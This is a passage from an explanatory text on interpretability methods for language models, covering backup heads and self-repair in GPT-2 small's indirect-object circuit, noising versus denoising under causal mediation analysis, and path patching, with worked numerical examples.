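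This score combines all of a candidate's interactions with the primary set. It also squares the changes, which loses their direction, so a head that becomes more harmful once the name movers are removed scores as high as one that becomes more helpful by the same amount.

The number of runs grows linearly with the number of heads. The 141 candidates require 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run: two for each candidate and one for the primary set. With 48 prompts on one GPU, the procedure took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B. An exhaustive search of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would have to test more than 500,000 pairs.

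#### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in the intact model. Their proof uses a small example in which the output is

q + (1 − q) · b

The value q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent. The backup head's activation, b, is 1. Another head, n, also has an activation of 1, but no other component uses it.

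With the primary heads present, the output is 1 whatever b is. Heads b and n have the same activation, removing either leaves the output unchanged, and the output's gradient with respect to each is zero. Any score based only on these measurements is therefore the same for both heads. With the primary heads removed, the output equals b, so removing b changes it from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

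The proof shows only that a backup can be invisible to such scores. In GPT-2 small, the documented backups already attend to the right name more than other heads do. Ranking heads by this attention alone identifies the backups very well, but the researcher has to know which attention pattern to look for.

#### What happens when the name movers go

On Gong and colleagues' prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 2.57. Zeroing the three name movers lowered it only to 2.29, although they had contributed 2.52 directly. The direct contributions of the other heads show where the compensation came from:

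| Heads | Intact model | Name movers zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The backup heads, which the paper emphasises, roughly tripled their contribution, but the other 133 heads account for slightly more of the compensation. Those 133 include the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress when the name movers are ablated.

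*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) supports this view, arguing that the opposition between such heads already exists in the intact model. The seven IOI heads that followed its predicted relation between ablation strength and response were all counterweights of this kind. Much of what looks like repair may therefore be the loss of this opposition.

The backups are also active before anyone removes a head, contributing 0.57. Their outputs grew steadily when Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in steps instead of zeroing them.

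Joint ablation shows how much the groups depend on each other:

| Heads zeroed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the single-head ablations. Neither group shows this excess when removed alone, so a researcher who tested only the name movers would have concluded that their effects add up. With all eleven heads removed, the logit difference was still about 1.27, half its original value, so other parts of the model must also favour the right name.

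#### How well the method finds known backups

Gong and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Damage from zeroing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Effect with the name movers gone, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
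| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with mean ablation | 0.974 |
| Conditional co-ablation, wrong primary sets with matched effects | about 0.40 |

The subtraction matters because some heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present. The ranking has an AUC of 0.941 but still contains some errors near the top. Four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, and six of the eight documented backups were in the top 20.

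These figures come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version gave 0.33 for single ablation, 0.91 for conditional co-ablation, and 0.82 for the best competing method that uses only the intact model. The latest version gives 0.665 for that competitor, so conditional co-ablation's lead over it depends heavily on the version.

To test whether any similar disruption would produce the same ranking, the researchers searched 5,000 random triplets for those closest to the name movers in damage, size of the output change and depth. The 16 best matches gave average AUCs of 0.397 and 0.405 on two new sets of prompts. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage that does.

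The evaluation could also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers too. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model, selecting heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation identified the five with an AUC of 0.983.

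Rescaling can't explain the result either. When the researchers held every normalisation divisor at its value from the intact model, the backups kept about 81% of their growth in effect. The AUC rose to 0.983 because many other heads no longer appeared to grow in effect.

#### Freezing a head's response

A head's output may change after an ablation without helping the model recover. To test whether it helps, researchers remove the primary set S and hold head u at the output it had in the intact model:

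repair(u | S) = m(S removed) − m(S removed, u frozen)

where m is the logit difference. Freezing differs from ablation because the head keeps its normal contribution and loses only its response to the removal. A parallel head that never changes its output has a repair of zero, even if the model depends on it completely.

Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so their response supports the answer. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 points by which their direct contribution had grown. Other components probably compensated for the freezing.

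Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets, although the random results varied widely. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method lowered it by 1.36, even though none were documented backups, possibly because they include negative name movers. A frozen negative name mover keeps lowering the logit difference at full strength, which would also prevent recovery. A large drop from freezing therefore shows that a head's response to the ablation matters, but not that the head took over the missing function.

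Gong and colleagues also tested whether removing their top eight had the same effect as removing the documented backups. They removed each group together with the name movers, and the resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, versus 1.24 for random groups. By this measure the match is only slightly better than chance, though they call it close. The match was better for the whole output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17 versus 0.47 for random groups.

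#### Other models and the need for a primary set

No other model has a comparable list of documented backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads selected by conditional co-ablation. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones, by factors of 1.9 to 22.5.

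However, random heads are an easy baseline to beat. Adding each model's ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than adding the selected heads in three of the eight models, and one gradient-based method did slightly better on average. The test shows that the method finds heads that matter for the task, but it doesn't show that these heads are dormant backups.

It also agreed only weakly with freezing outside the documented backups. Across four kinds of primary set and three prompt templates, the rank correlation between a head's score and its measured repair averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations.

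The main limit is that the analyst must supply the primary set. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers. Single-head ablation is a poor way to find such a set, because self-repair hides the damage from removing its members. Direct contributions are more useful, since the name movers add 2.52 points before any ablation. An incomplete set can be enough, as one name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94. Including the wrong heads does more harm. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

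### Searching for a backup circuit

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for backups by removing a whole circuit and searching again. They studied how models choose between animate nouns, such as "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the", and inanimate nouns, such as "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". Their metric was the average logit of about 450 animate nouns minus that of about 450 inanimate ones.

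For each of four models, they used gradients to rank the connections between components and kept the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. They measured faithfulness as the share of the gap between the two prompts that returns when the circuit's connections carry clean values and all others carry corrupted ones. They then excluded these connections and repeated the search. In a separate test, they excluded only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

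| Model | Original circuit | Best new circuit, original barred | Best new circuit, top 20 barred | All other connections, top 20 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.862 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The new searches found almost nothing. Punzo and colleagues conclude that no strong, compact backup appears under their method. They accept that a backup could be spread over many connections, or could appear with a different metric or dataset.

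The last column suggests that the second search was unlikely to succeed. With the top 20 connections corrupted, the rest of the model restored only 1% to 6% of the gap. A smaller circuit within the rest could do much better only by leaving out connections that work against the answer. The searches therefore add little to the finding that the 20 connections are necessary.

These connections may be necessary because they carry the input, even if later steps have backups. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-ranked connections carries the input tokens to the first MLP. If this connection carries the wrong verb, later components receive misleading information, and any backup among them would have little correct information to use. Similarly, in the IOI task, a search for backup name movers would probably fail if the second "John" were corrupted near the input, even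 though those heads exist.

The original circuits may also have contained backups. In three of the four models, they included 7% to 13% of all connections, and barring those connections would also have barred any backups among them. The null result is therefore evidence against a separate compact route from the verb to the answer, but only weak evidence against backups for individual steps. Researchers could test for those backups by leaving the verb's route intact, removing only the late MLPs that write the preference for animate nouns, and measuring whether other components' effects grow.

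## What patching one component says about mediation

Because of self-repair, a head's measured effect depends on what the other components are doing. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a treatment works through several routes at once. They separate the routes with causal mediation analysis, which also explains why noising and denoising the same head can give different results.

### Direct and indirect effects

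In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a conference paper from 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Here the drug is the treatment, recovery is the outcome, and aspirin is a mediator, which is a variable on a path between the two. Pearl distinguishes three effects:

- The total effect is the change in recovery when patients get the drug and take however much aspirin they then want.
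- The natural direct effect is the change when they get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they may not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives the example of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither works against the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, and the drug's whole effect comes from its interaction with the protein.

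Researchers can run a language model on a prompt, run it again with one activation changed, and compare the results. Doctors can't make this comparison for a single patient, because they can't observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to apply mediation analysis to language models using this kind of comparison.

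A study of gender bias used prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In one example, the probabilities are 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. Each effect is the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. A neuron's indirect effect is measured by keeping the word "nurse" but giving the neuron the value it has for "man". The direct effect is measured by changing the word to "man" but holding the neuron at its value for "nurse".

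Vig and colleagues also altered heads' attention weights, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, altering ten heads together had as much effect as altering all 144. For the heads with the largest indirect effects, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model isn't linear. They showed that the effects add up if switching the mediator changes the output by the same amount under both prompts.

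Neurons gave a very different result. Their separate indirect effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but altering all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. But some of the gap may come from the metric. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3. If many neurons had small effects that added up to 4.0, and their changes to the ratio multiplied in this way, their joint effect would be e⁴ − 1 ≈ 54.

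### Four runs for one head

Measuring both the noising and the denoising effect of one head on one prompt pair takes four runs. In this invented example, the output is the logit difference:

| Prompt | Head's output comes from | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean run | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | Clean run | 0.5 |
| Clean | Corrupted run | 2.8 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted run | 0 |

Noising the head lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.8, an effect of 0.2. Denoising it raises the logit difference from 0 to 0.5, an effect of 0.5. The effects differ because the rest of the model runs on the clean input when the head is noised and on the corrupted input when it is denoised.

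In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues work out what each of these numbers estimates. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect, which is the change that the head alone causes while everything that bypasses it stays at its corrupted value. Noising gives the same effect plus an interaction:

noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

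Here Y is the logit difference. The first word in each bracket is the prompt, and the second is the run that supplies the head's output. The terms follow the order of the table's rows, so the interaction is 3.0 − 0.5 − 2.8 + 0 = −0.3. Adding it to the pure indirect effect of 0.5 gives the noising effect of 0.2.

The remaining part is the pure direct effect, which comes from switching everything except the head. In the example this is 2.8 − 0 = 2.8. The three parts add up to the total effect: 0.5 + 2.8 − 0.3 = 3.0.

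This interaction has the opposite sign from the one in pair ablation. If we treat the head as one member of a pair and everything that bypasses it as the other, corrupting the head causes 0.2 damage, corrupting the rest causes 2.5, and corrupting both causes 3.0. The joint damage exceeds the sum by 0.3, so a negative interaction in the mediation formula corresponds to superadditive damage.

The names can also be misleading, so it is safer to compare papers by their formulas. Pearl's natural indirect effect holds the treatment at its baseline value, so it corresponds to denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention and use the same name for the noising effect.

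Whether an effect counts as "pure" depends on which prompt is the baseline. Suppose a researcher swaps the labels in the example, making the second prompt the clean one. The four outputs stay the same, but the change of 0.2 is now the pure indirect effect, with its sign reversed, and the change of 0.5 contains the interaction. The runs show that the head matters less when the rest of the model has the first prompt, but not that one number is the true effect and the other a distortion of it.

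Measuring both directions takes about twice as many runs as measuring one. All heads share the same clean and corrupted runs, so testing the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs for each prompt pair.

### Why every head has a bypass

A head adds its output to the residual stream, which already carries everything from earlier layers. The other eleven heads in the layer add their outputs at the same point. The stream after the attention sublayer is therefore

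z = r + h

where h is the head's contribution and r is everything else. Patching replaces h and leaves r as it was. Later components read only the sum, so their response to a change in h can depend on r. No choice of head avoids this, because all heads write to the same stream.

If the later layers were affine, meaning that the output was a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of z, a given change in h would have the same effect whatever r was. The interaction would then be zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that in general

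interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference in the head's contribution between the two prompts, δ_B is the difference in the bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation between the four runs. The interaction is zero if any of the three is zero.

An example with single numbers shows why similar prompts help. Suppose the later layers turn z into the output 4z − z²/2, which flattens as z grows. Switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt raises h from 0 to 1 and r from 0 to 2. With prompts half as far apart, h rises only to 0.5 and r to 1.

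| | Prompts far apart | Prompts half as far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 7.5 | 4.875 |
| Corrupted run with clean head | 3.5 | 1.875 |
| Clean run with corrupted head | 6 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 1.5 | 1.375 |
| Denoising effect | 3.5 | 1.875 |
| Interaction | −2 | −0.5 |

Halving the distance between the two prompts' activations roughly halves the denoising effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter, because the interaction depends on the product of the two differences. Prompts that differ in a single word can still have very different activations.

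Part of this was checked on six heads of the IOI circuit by moving each head's replacement activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when only the head's difference changes and the curvature stays about the same.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Researchers often use patching to rank heads and keep the top ones, so a large interaction can change which heads they study. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and compared the rankings:

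| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A word changes gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlation was even weaker in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. These figures weight all heads equally, including the many with almost no effect, whose order is partly noise. A low correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that the two methods disagree about the important heads.

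The researchers attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts. But in the two tasks with the highest correlations, it is also true that either prompt in a pair could serve as the clean one. Suppose the right answer in an IOI pair is "Mary" for prompt P and "John" for prompt Q. Noising with P as the clean prompt and denoising with Q as the clean prompt both involve running P with the head's output from Q. The right and wrong answers trade places and the subtraction is reversed, so the two sign changes cancel and the effects are equal.

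If a dataset contains each pair equally often in both orders, the average noising and denoising effects must be the same, however large the interaction is on any one pair. Choosing names at random should roughly balance an IOI dataset in this way, so the 0.919 may reflect the symmetry of the prompts as much as their similarity. Measuring the interaction on each pair before averaging would help distinguish the two explanations.

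### Which heads each direction misses

The unrelated-name prompts don't have this symmetry, and there the two effects differ greatly even for heads at the centre of the IOI circuit. The following averages come from 1,000 prompt pairs:

| Head | Role | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
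| 10.10 | Backup name-mover | 0.11 | 0.48 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.25 | −1.61 | 0.37 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest noising effect. Patching its clean output into a corrupted run greatly raises the right name's score. Patching its corrupted output into a clean run lowers the score only a little, because other components compensate for most of the loss.

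Head 9.6 drops from second place to 142nd because noising it makes the model do better. Some of that drop comes from ranking by signed values, which puts every head with a negative effect at the bottom. Ranked by the size of its noising effect, 9.6 would be ninth. To find heads that matter in either direction, an analyst should sort by size and report the sign separately.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are among the top 26 by noising effect, but only one of them, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by denoising effect. This is because the corrupted prompt contains three different names, so these heads have no repetition to detect. None of those names is "Mary" or "John", so even if a restored S-inhibition head directs the name movers to the right position, they will copy a different name from that position.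 A denoising effect near zero is therefore partly a result of the choice of prompts, and it doesn't show that the head is irrelevant on the clean prompt.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, describe a medical counterpart. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus. In their simplified example, the inflammation leads to cancer only if the reflux continues; if the reflux stops, the damage heals. The damage matters only while its cause is present, much as the repeated-name signal matters only when the prompt also supplies the names. Ikram and VanderWeele argue that researchers can learn about the mechanism from such an interaction and shouldn't treat it as a nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of interactions in transformers.

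The denoising effect also varied widely across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than the average effect for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. With 1,000 pairs the averages are precise, but they are poor predictions of the effect on a single prompt.

### Interaction with particular heads

The mediated interaction compares a head with everything that bypasses it, so it can't show which other heads are responsible. To identify those heads, the researchers removed particular heads and measured the rest again.

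Removing the three name movers raised the noising effect of backup head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup, but the head's mediated interaction was only −0.07. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which Wang and colleagues had described as similar to name movers, had more strongly negative interactions. Yet removing the name movers changed these heads' noising effects by less than 0.02. A negative mediated interaction therefore does not reliably indicate that a head will take over from the name movers.

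Removing the name movers changed some heads' effects from negative to positive. Backup head 11.2 went from −0.36 to 0.24, and negative name mover 10.7 went from −1.25 to 0.27. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 instead halved the harm from both negative name movers. The S-inhibition heads help the negative name movers find the name they suppress, so some of 10.7's harm depends on heads that are otherwise useful.

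Interactions between groups of heads can make a test of a whole circuit misleading. Replacing the outputs of the 26 IOI heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by about 1.1 when the circuit had already been replaced. A faithfulness score measures the contribution of these outside heads only while the circuit works, so it doesn't measure how much they push the output towards the wrong name once the circuit fails.

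The same kind of test revealed an overlap that earlier work on the greater-than task had missed. That work described the first four MLPs mainly as a chain, in which each relies on the ones before it. Removing MLP 1 lowered the metric by 0.37 and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52, but removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of the two separate effects. This suggests that MLP 2 can partly make up for the loss of MLP 1. Mean and resample ablation gave similar results.

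### Necessary and sufficient components

Interpretability researchers often use patching results to claim that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual definitions. A component is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, which researchers test by ablation. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, which they test by denoising.

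Denoising is a weaker test than this definition suggests. In a corrupted run, the other components still process the sentence's grammar and lead the model to predict a name. The restored activation may also contain the work of many earlier components. A name mover's clean output already reflects what the duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads did in the clean run, so it can restore the answer while those heads remain corrupted. This shows that the name mover's output is enough at that point in the computation, but not that the model could have produced that output without the earlier heads.

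Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Suppose two heads each write 2 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", and the model answers "Mary" if their sum is positive. On a "John" prompt the sum is −2. Patching in one head from a "Mary" prompt changes the sum to 1, so either head is sufficient to switch the answer. On a "Mary" prompt, zeroing one head lowers the sum from 4 to 2 and the model still answers "Mary", so neither head is necessary.

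*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a general proof, for a simplified model in which ablation removes weights, that neither a component's patching effect nor its ablation effect limits the other without further assumptions. Patching measures how much the component's signal differs between two prompts, while ablation measures how strong the signal is on one of them. In the earlier example of a head that writes 8 on every IOI prompt, patching has no effect, but zeroing removes nearly all of the logit difference.

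Claims in published papers often go further than either test allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. One common pattern is to patch a set of components, observe a change in the output, and call the set "the" mechanism. This shows that changing these components is enough to shift the average output, but not whether the model needs them or whether another set would work as well.

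Joshi and colleagues add that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which an average can't establish. This is a fair criticism of how researchers report results, but it is easier to address in a language model than in medicine because, as Vig and colleagues pointed out, researchers can run the same prompt with and without the change. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed, since the meaning of "without the head" depends on whether later heads are allowed to respond.

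Testing in both directions also improves automated searches for circuits. Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by noising alone, denoising alone and a combination of the two, on IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small. When the circuits had the same number of edges, removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage than removing the noising circuits. Run on their own, the combined and noising circuits performed about equally well, and the denoising circuits did worse. The combined search also gave more consistent circuits across random seeds.

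For a single head, the measured effects are more informative than the labels "necessary" and "sufficient". The head in the four-run example is neither, since the model scores 2.8 without it and only 0.5 with it alone restored. Reporting its effect as "0.2 by noising and 0.5 by denoising" also shows how much the head changes the score in each test.

### Compiled models have few interactions

The correct circuit in a real language model is unknown, so researchers also test their methods on transformers with known circuits. Tracr produces such models by translating short programs directly into weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 of them. In 99, it was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair they tested. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

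This happens because Tracr stores each variable of the program in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can produce an interaction only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, such as by comparing two counts. In most of these programs, the effects of the component and its bypass add together.

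Noising and denoising therefore give the same ranking in most compiled models, and ranking components one at a time works well. A search method can get a perfect score on these models and still miss a name mover or an induction head in GPT-2 small. High scores on compiled models show that a method can handle circuits whose parts contribute separately, but they are weak evidence that it can handle backups or heads that matter only when other heads are working.

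The benchmark *InterpBench* (2024) is somewhat more realistic because its 86 transformers are trained rather than compiled. Of these, 85 are trained to follow the circuits of Tracr models and one to follow a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The measurements on the 129 compiled programs don't apply directly to these networks because the trained weights are less tidy. But the training required each component to respond to patching as its counterpart in the known circuit does, and continued until the answers matched every time on the test data. If patching two parts of the original program has additive effects on its answer, the trained copy should behave in much the same way. More natural weights may therefore not be enough to make a benchmark a good test for interactions. The circuits would also need to contain backups and heads that depend on one another.

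## Path patching: following an effect along one route

Patching a head's output shows how much the head matters, but not which later components use what it writes. For example, a change in S-inhibition head 7.9 could reach the answer directly, or it could go through the name movers or the negative name movers. Path patching lets the change travel along one chosen route and blocks the others.

### Four runs for one route

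In the procedure of Wang and colleagues, the researcher chooses a sender, which is the head under study, and a receiver, which is an input to some later part of the model. The receiver can be a later head's query, key or value input, or the final residual stream, which the model turns into logits. To test whether head 7.9 affects the answer through the query of name mover 9.9, the researcher would do the following:

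1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those activations too.
3. Run the clean prompt again, giving 7.9 its output from the corrupted run and holding every other head at its clean output. Record what 9.9's query becomes.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, setting 9.9's query to the recorded value and changing nothing else directly.
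5. Subtract the new logit difference from the clean one.

| Part of the model | Third run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Has its corrupted output | Has its clean output |
| Receiver | Takes a new value, which the researcher records | Has the recorded value |
| Other heads | Stay at their clean outputs | Respond normally |
| MLPs and normalisation | Respond normally | Respond normally |

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the third run already gives the new logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts.

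Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks indirect routes such as 7.9 → 8.6 → 9.9. The MLPs are not held fixed, so a route from 7.9 through the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 still counts as direct. This suits a study of how heads affect one another, but it changes the size of the measured effect. If corrupting a head removes the 0.5 points it adds to the logit difference, and a later MLP that used to subtract 0.2 in response stops doing so, the measured effect on the logits is 0.3 rather than the 0.5 it would be with the MLP frozen.

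Like the jet-tagger study, *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) uses the name "path patching" for ordinary activation patching, which measures a head's total effect. Path patching and activation patching would agree for head 11.7, which had the largest effect in that study, because GPT-2 small has no later heads that could pass its effect on. They can differ a lot for heads in earlier layers.

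### Splitting a total effect of 1.0

In an invented example, a sender affects the logit difference directly and also through one receiver. Corrupting each route separately, and then both, gives these results:

| Direct route | Route through the receiver | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3.5 | – |
| Corrupted | Clean | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 2.5 | 1.0 |

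The last row is ordinary activation patching, which corrupts everything the sender writes. The two routes account for 0.3 and 0.6 of the total effect of 1.0. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both routes are corrupted.

The direct route's effect therefore depends on the state of the other route. It is 0.3 when the receiver's input is clean and 2.9 − 2.5 = 0.4 when that input is corrupted. Either 30% or 40% is a correct figure for the direct share of the effect, so the report needs to include whether the other route was clean or corrupted.

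In a real model, a gap of 0.1 could also come from an untested third route. Corrupting the two known routes together would help distinguish these explanations. If the drop is 1.0, the two routes interact, but if it is 0.9, their effects add up and the remaining 0.1 travels by another route.

### From the logits back through the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found most of the IOI circuit by repeating this test. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and tested every head as a possible sender. They then used the inputs of the heads they had identified as the next receivers.

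| Receiver | Position of the sender's output | Heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | Final "to" | Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name movers' queries | Final "to" | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0; induction heads 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition heads' keys | Second "John" | Duplicate-token head 0.10; induction heads 5.8, 5.9 |
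| Induction heads' keys | "went" | Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 |

In the first step, corrupting a name mover's route to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference, while corrupting a negative name mover's route caused a large rise. On average, the name movers gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). The negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower those names' logits. If one attended fully to a name, that name would be among the five tokens it lowered most in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

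The researchers next asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". The heads' values seemed only to copy the word at the attended position. Their key at "Mary" depends only on the text up to that point, which doesn't yet contain a repeated name. That left their queries. Four earlier heads had a clear effect through them. When the researchers corrupted all four routes together, the name movers paid less attention to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

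These four S-inhibition heads put 51% of their attention on the second "John", so the researchers looked for heads that write useful information there. They sorted these into duplicate-token and induction heads by where each one attends. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 showed effects of opposite sign through the S-inhibition heads' keys and values, and patching the whole output of either head would combine the two effects.

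A large direct effect on the logits is a poor guide to how much the circuit depends on a head. The circuit scores about 3 points when run alone. Removing all three name movers lowered the score to 2.11, but removing the four S-inhibition heads lowered it to 0.24. Removing the duplicate-token heads left a score of 0.60, the induction heads 0.97 and the previous-token heads 1.31. Other heads can take over from the name movers, but they probably also need the signal from the S-inhibition heads.

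Path patching therefore shows that the intact model uses a route, but it does not show that the model needs that route to get the answer. The third run holds the other heads fixed, so it revealed the name movers' effect, most of which self-repair hides in an ordinary ablation. Holding those heads fixed also kept the backup heads from responding, so this search missed them.

#### What travels along the route

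The corrupted prompts change all the names at once, so these effects don't show what information a route carries. To find out, Wang and colleagues used altered sentences that separated the name signal from the position signal. When the patched outputs of the S-inhibition heads signalled both the wrong name and the wrong position, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher than the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had been lower.

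They then tested the duplicate-token and induction heads in the same way. Altering the position signal in these heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that came from altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Using different names in the same positions caused less than 8%. The position signal therefore seems to come from these earlier heads, while the name may come directly from the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads attend to.

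The position signal also seems to be relative. When the researchers patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two "Johns", the logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. None of these findings follows from the path patching results alone.

### Testing a whole set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. Its test reverses the original logic: the researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, corrupts the input to all the others, and checks that the output stays the same.

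Paths overlap, so the method first gives each one its own copy of the input. Suppose a small network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its result to a residual stream:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Labelling the copies gives

y = f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄

The path through both layers starts at x₁, so changing x₁ alone corrupts only that path. If f₀ doubles its input, f₁ triples it and the clean x is 1, the output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing x₁ to 0 reduces the output to 3 × (0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6, so this path matters.

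To score a claim, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare two average changes:

proportion explained = 1 − (change with the supposedly unimportant paths corrupted) / (change with every path under study corrupted)

#### How much the usual account of induction explains

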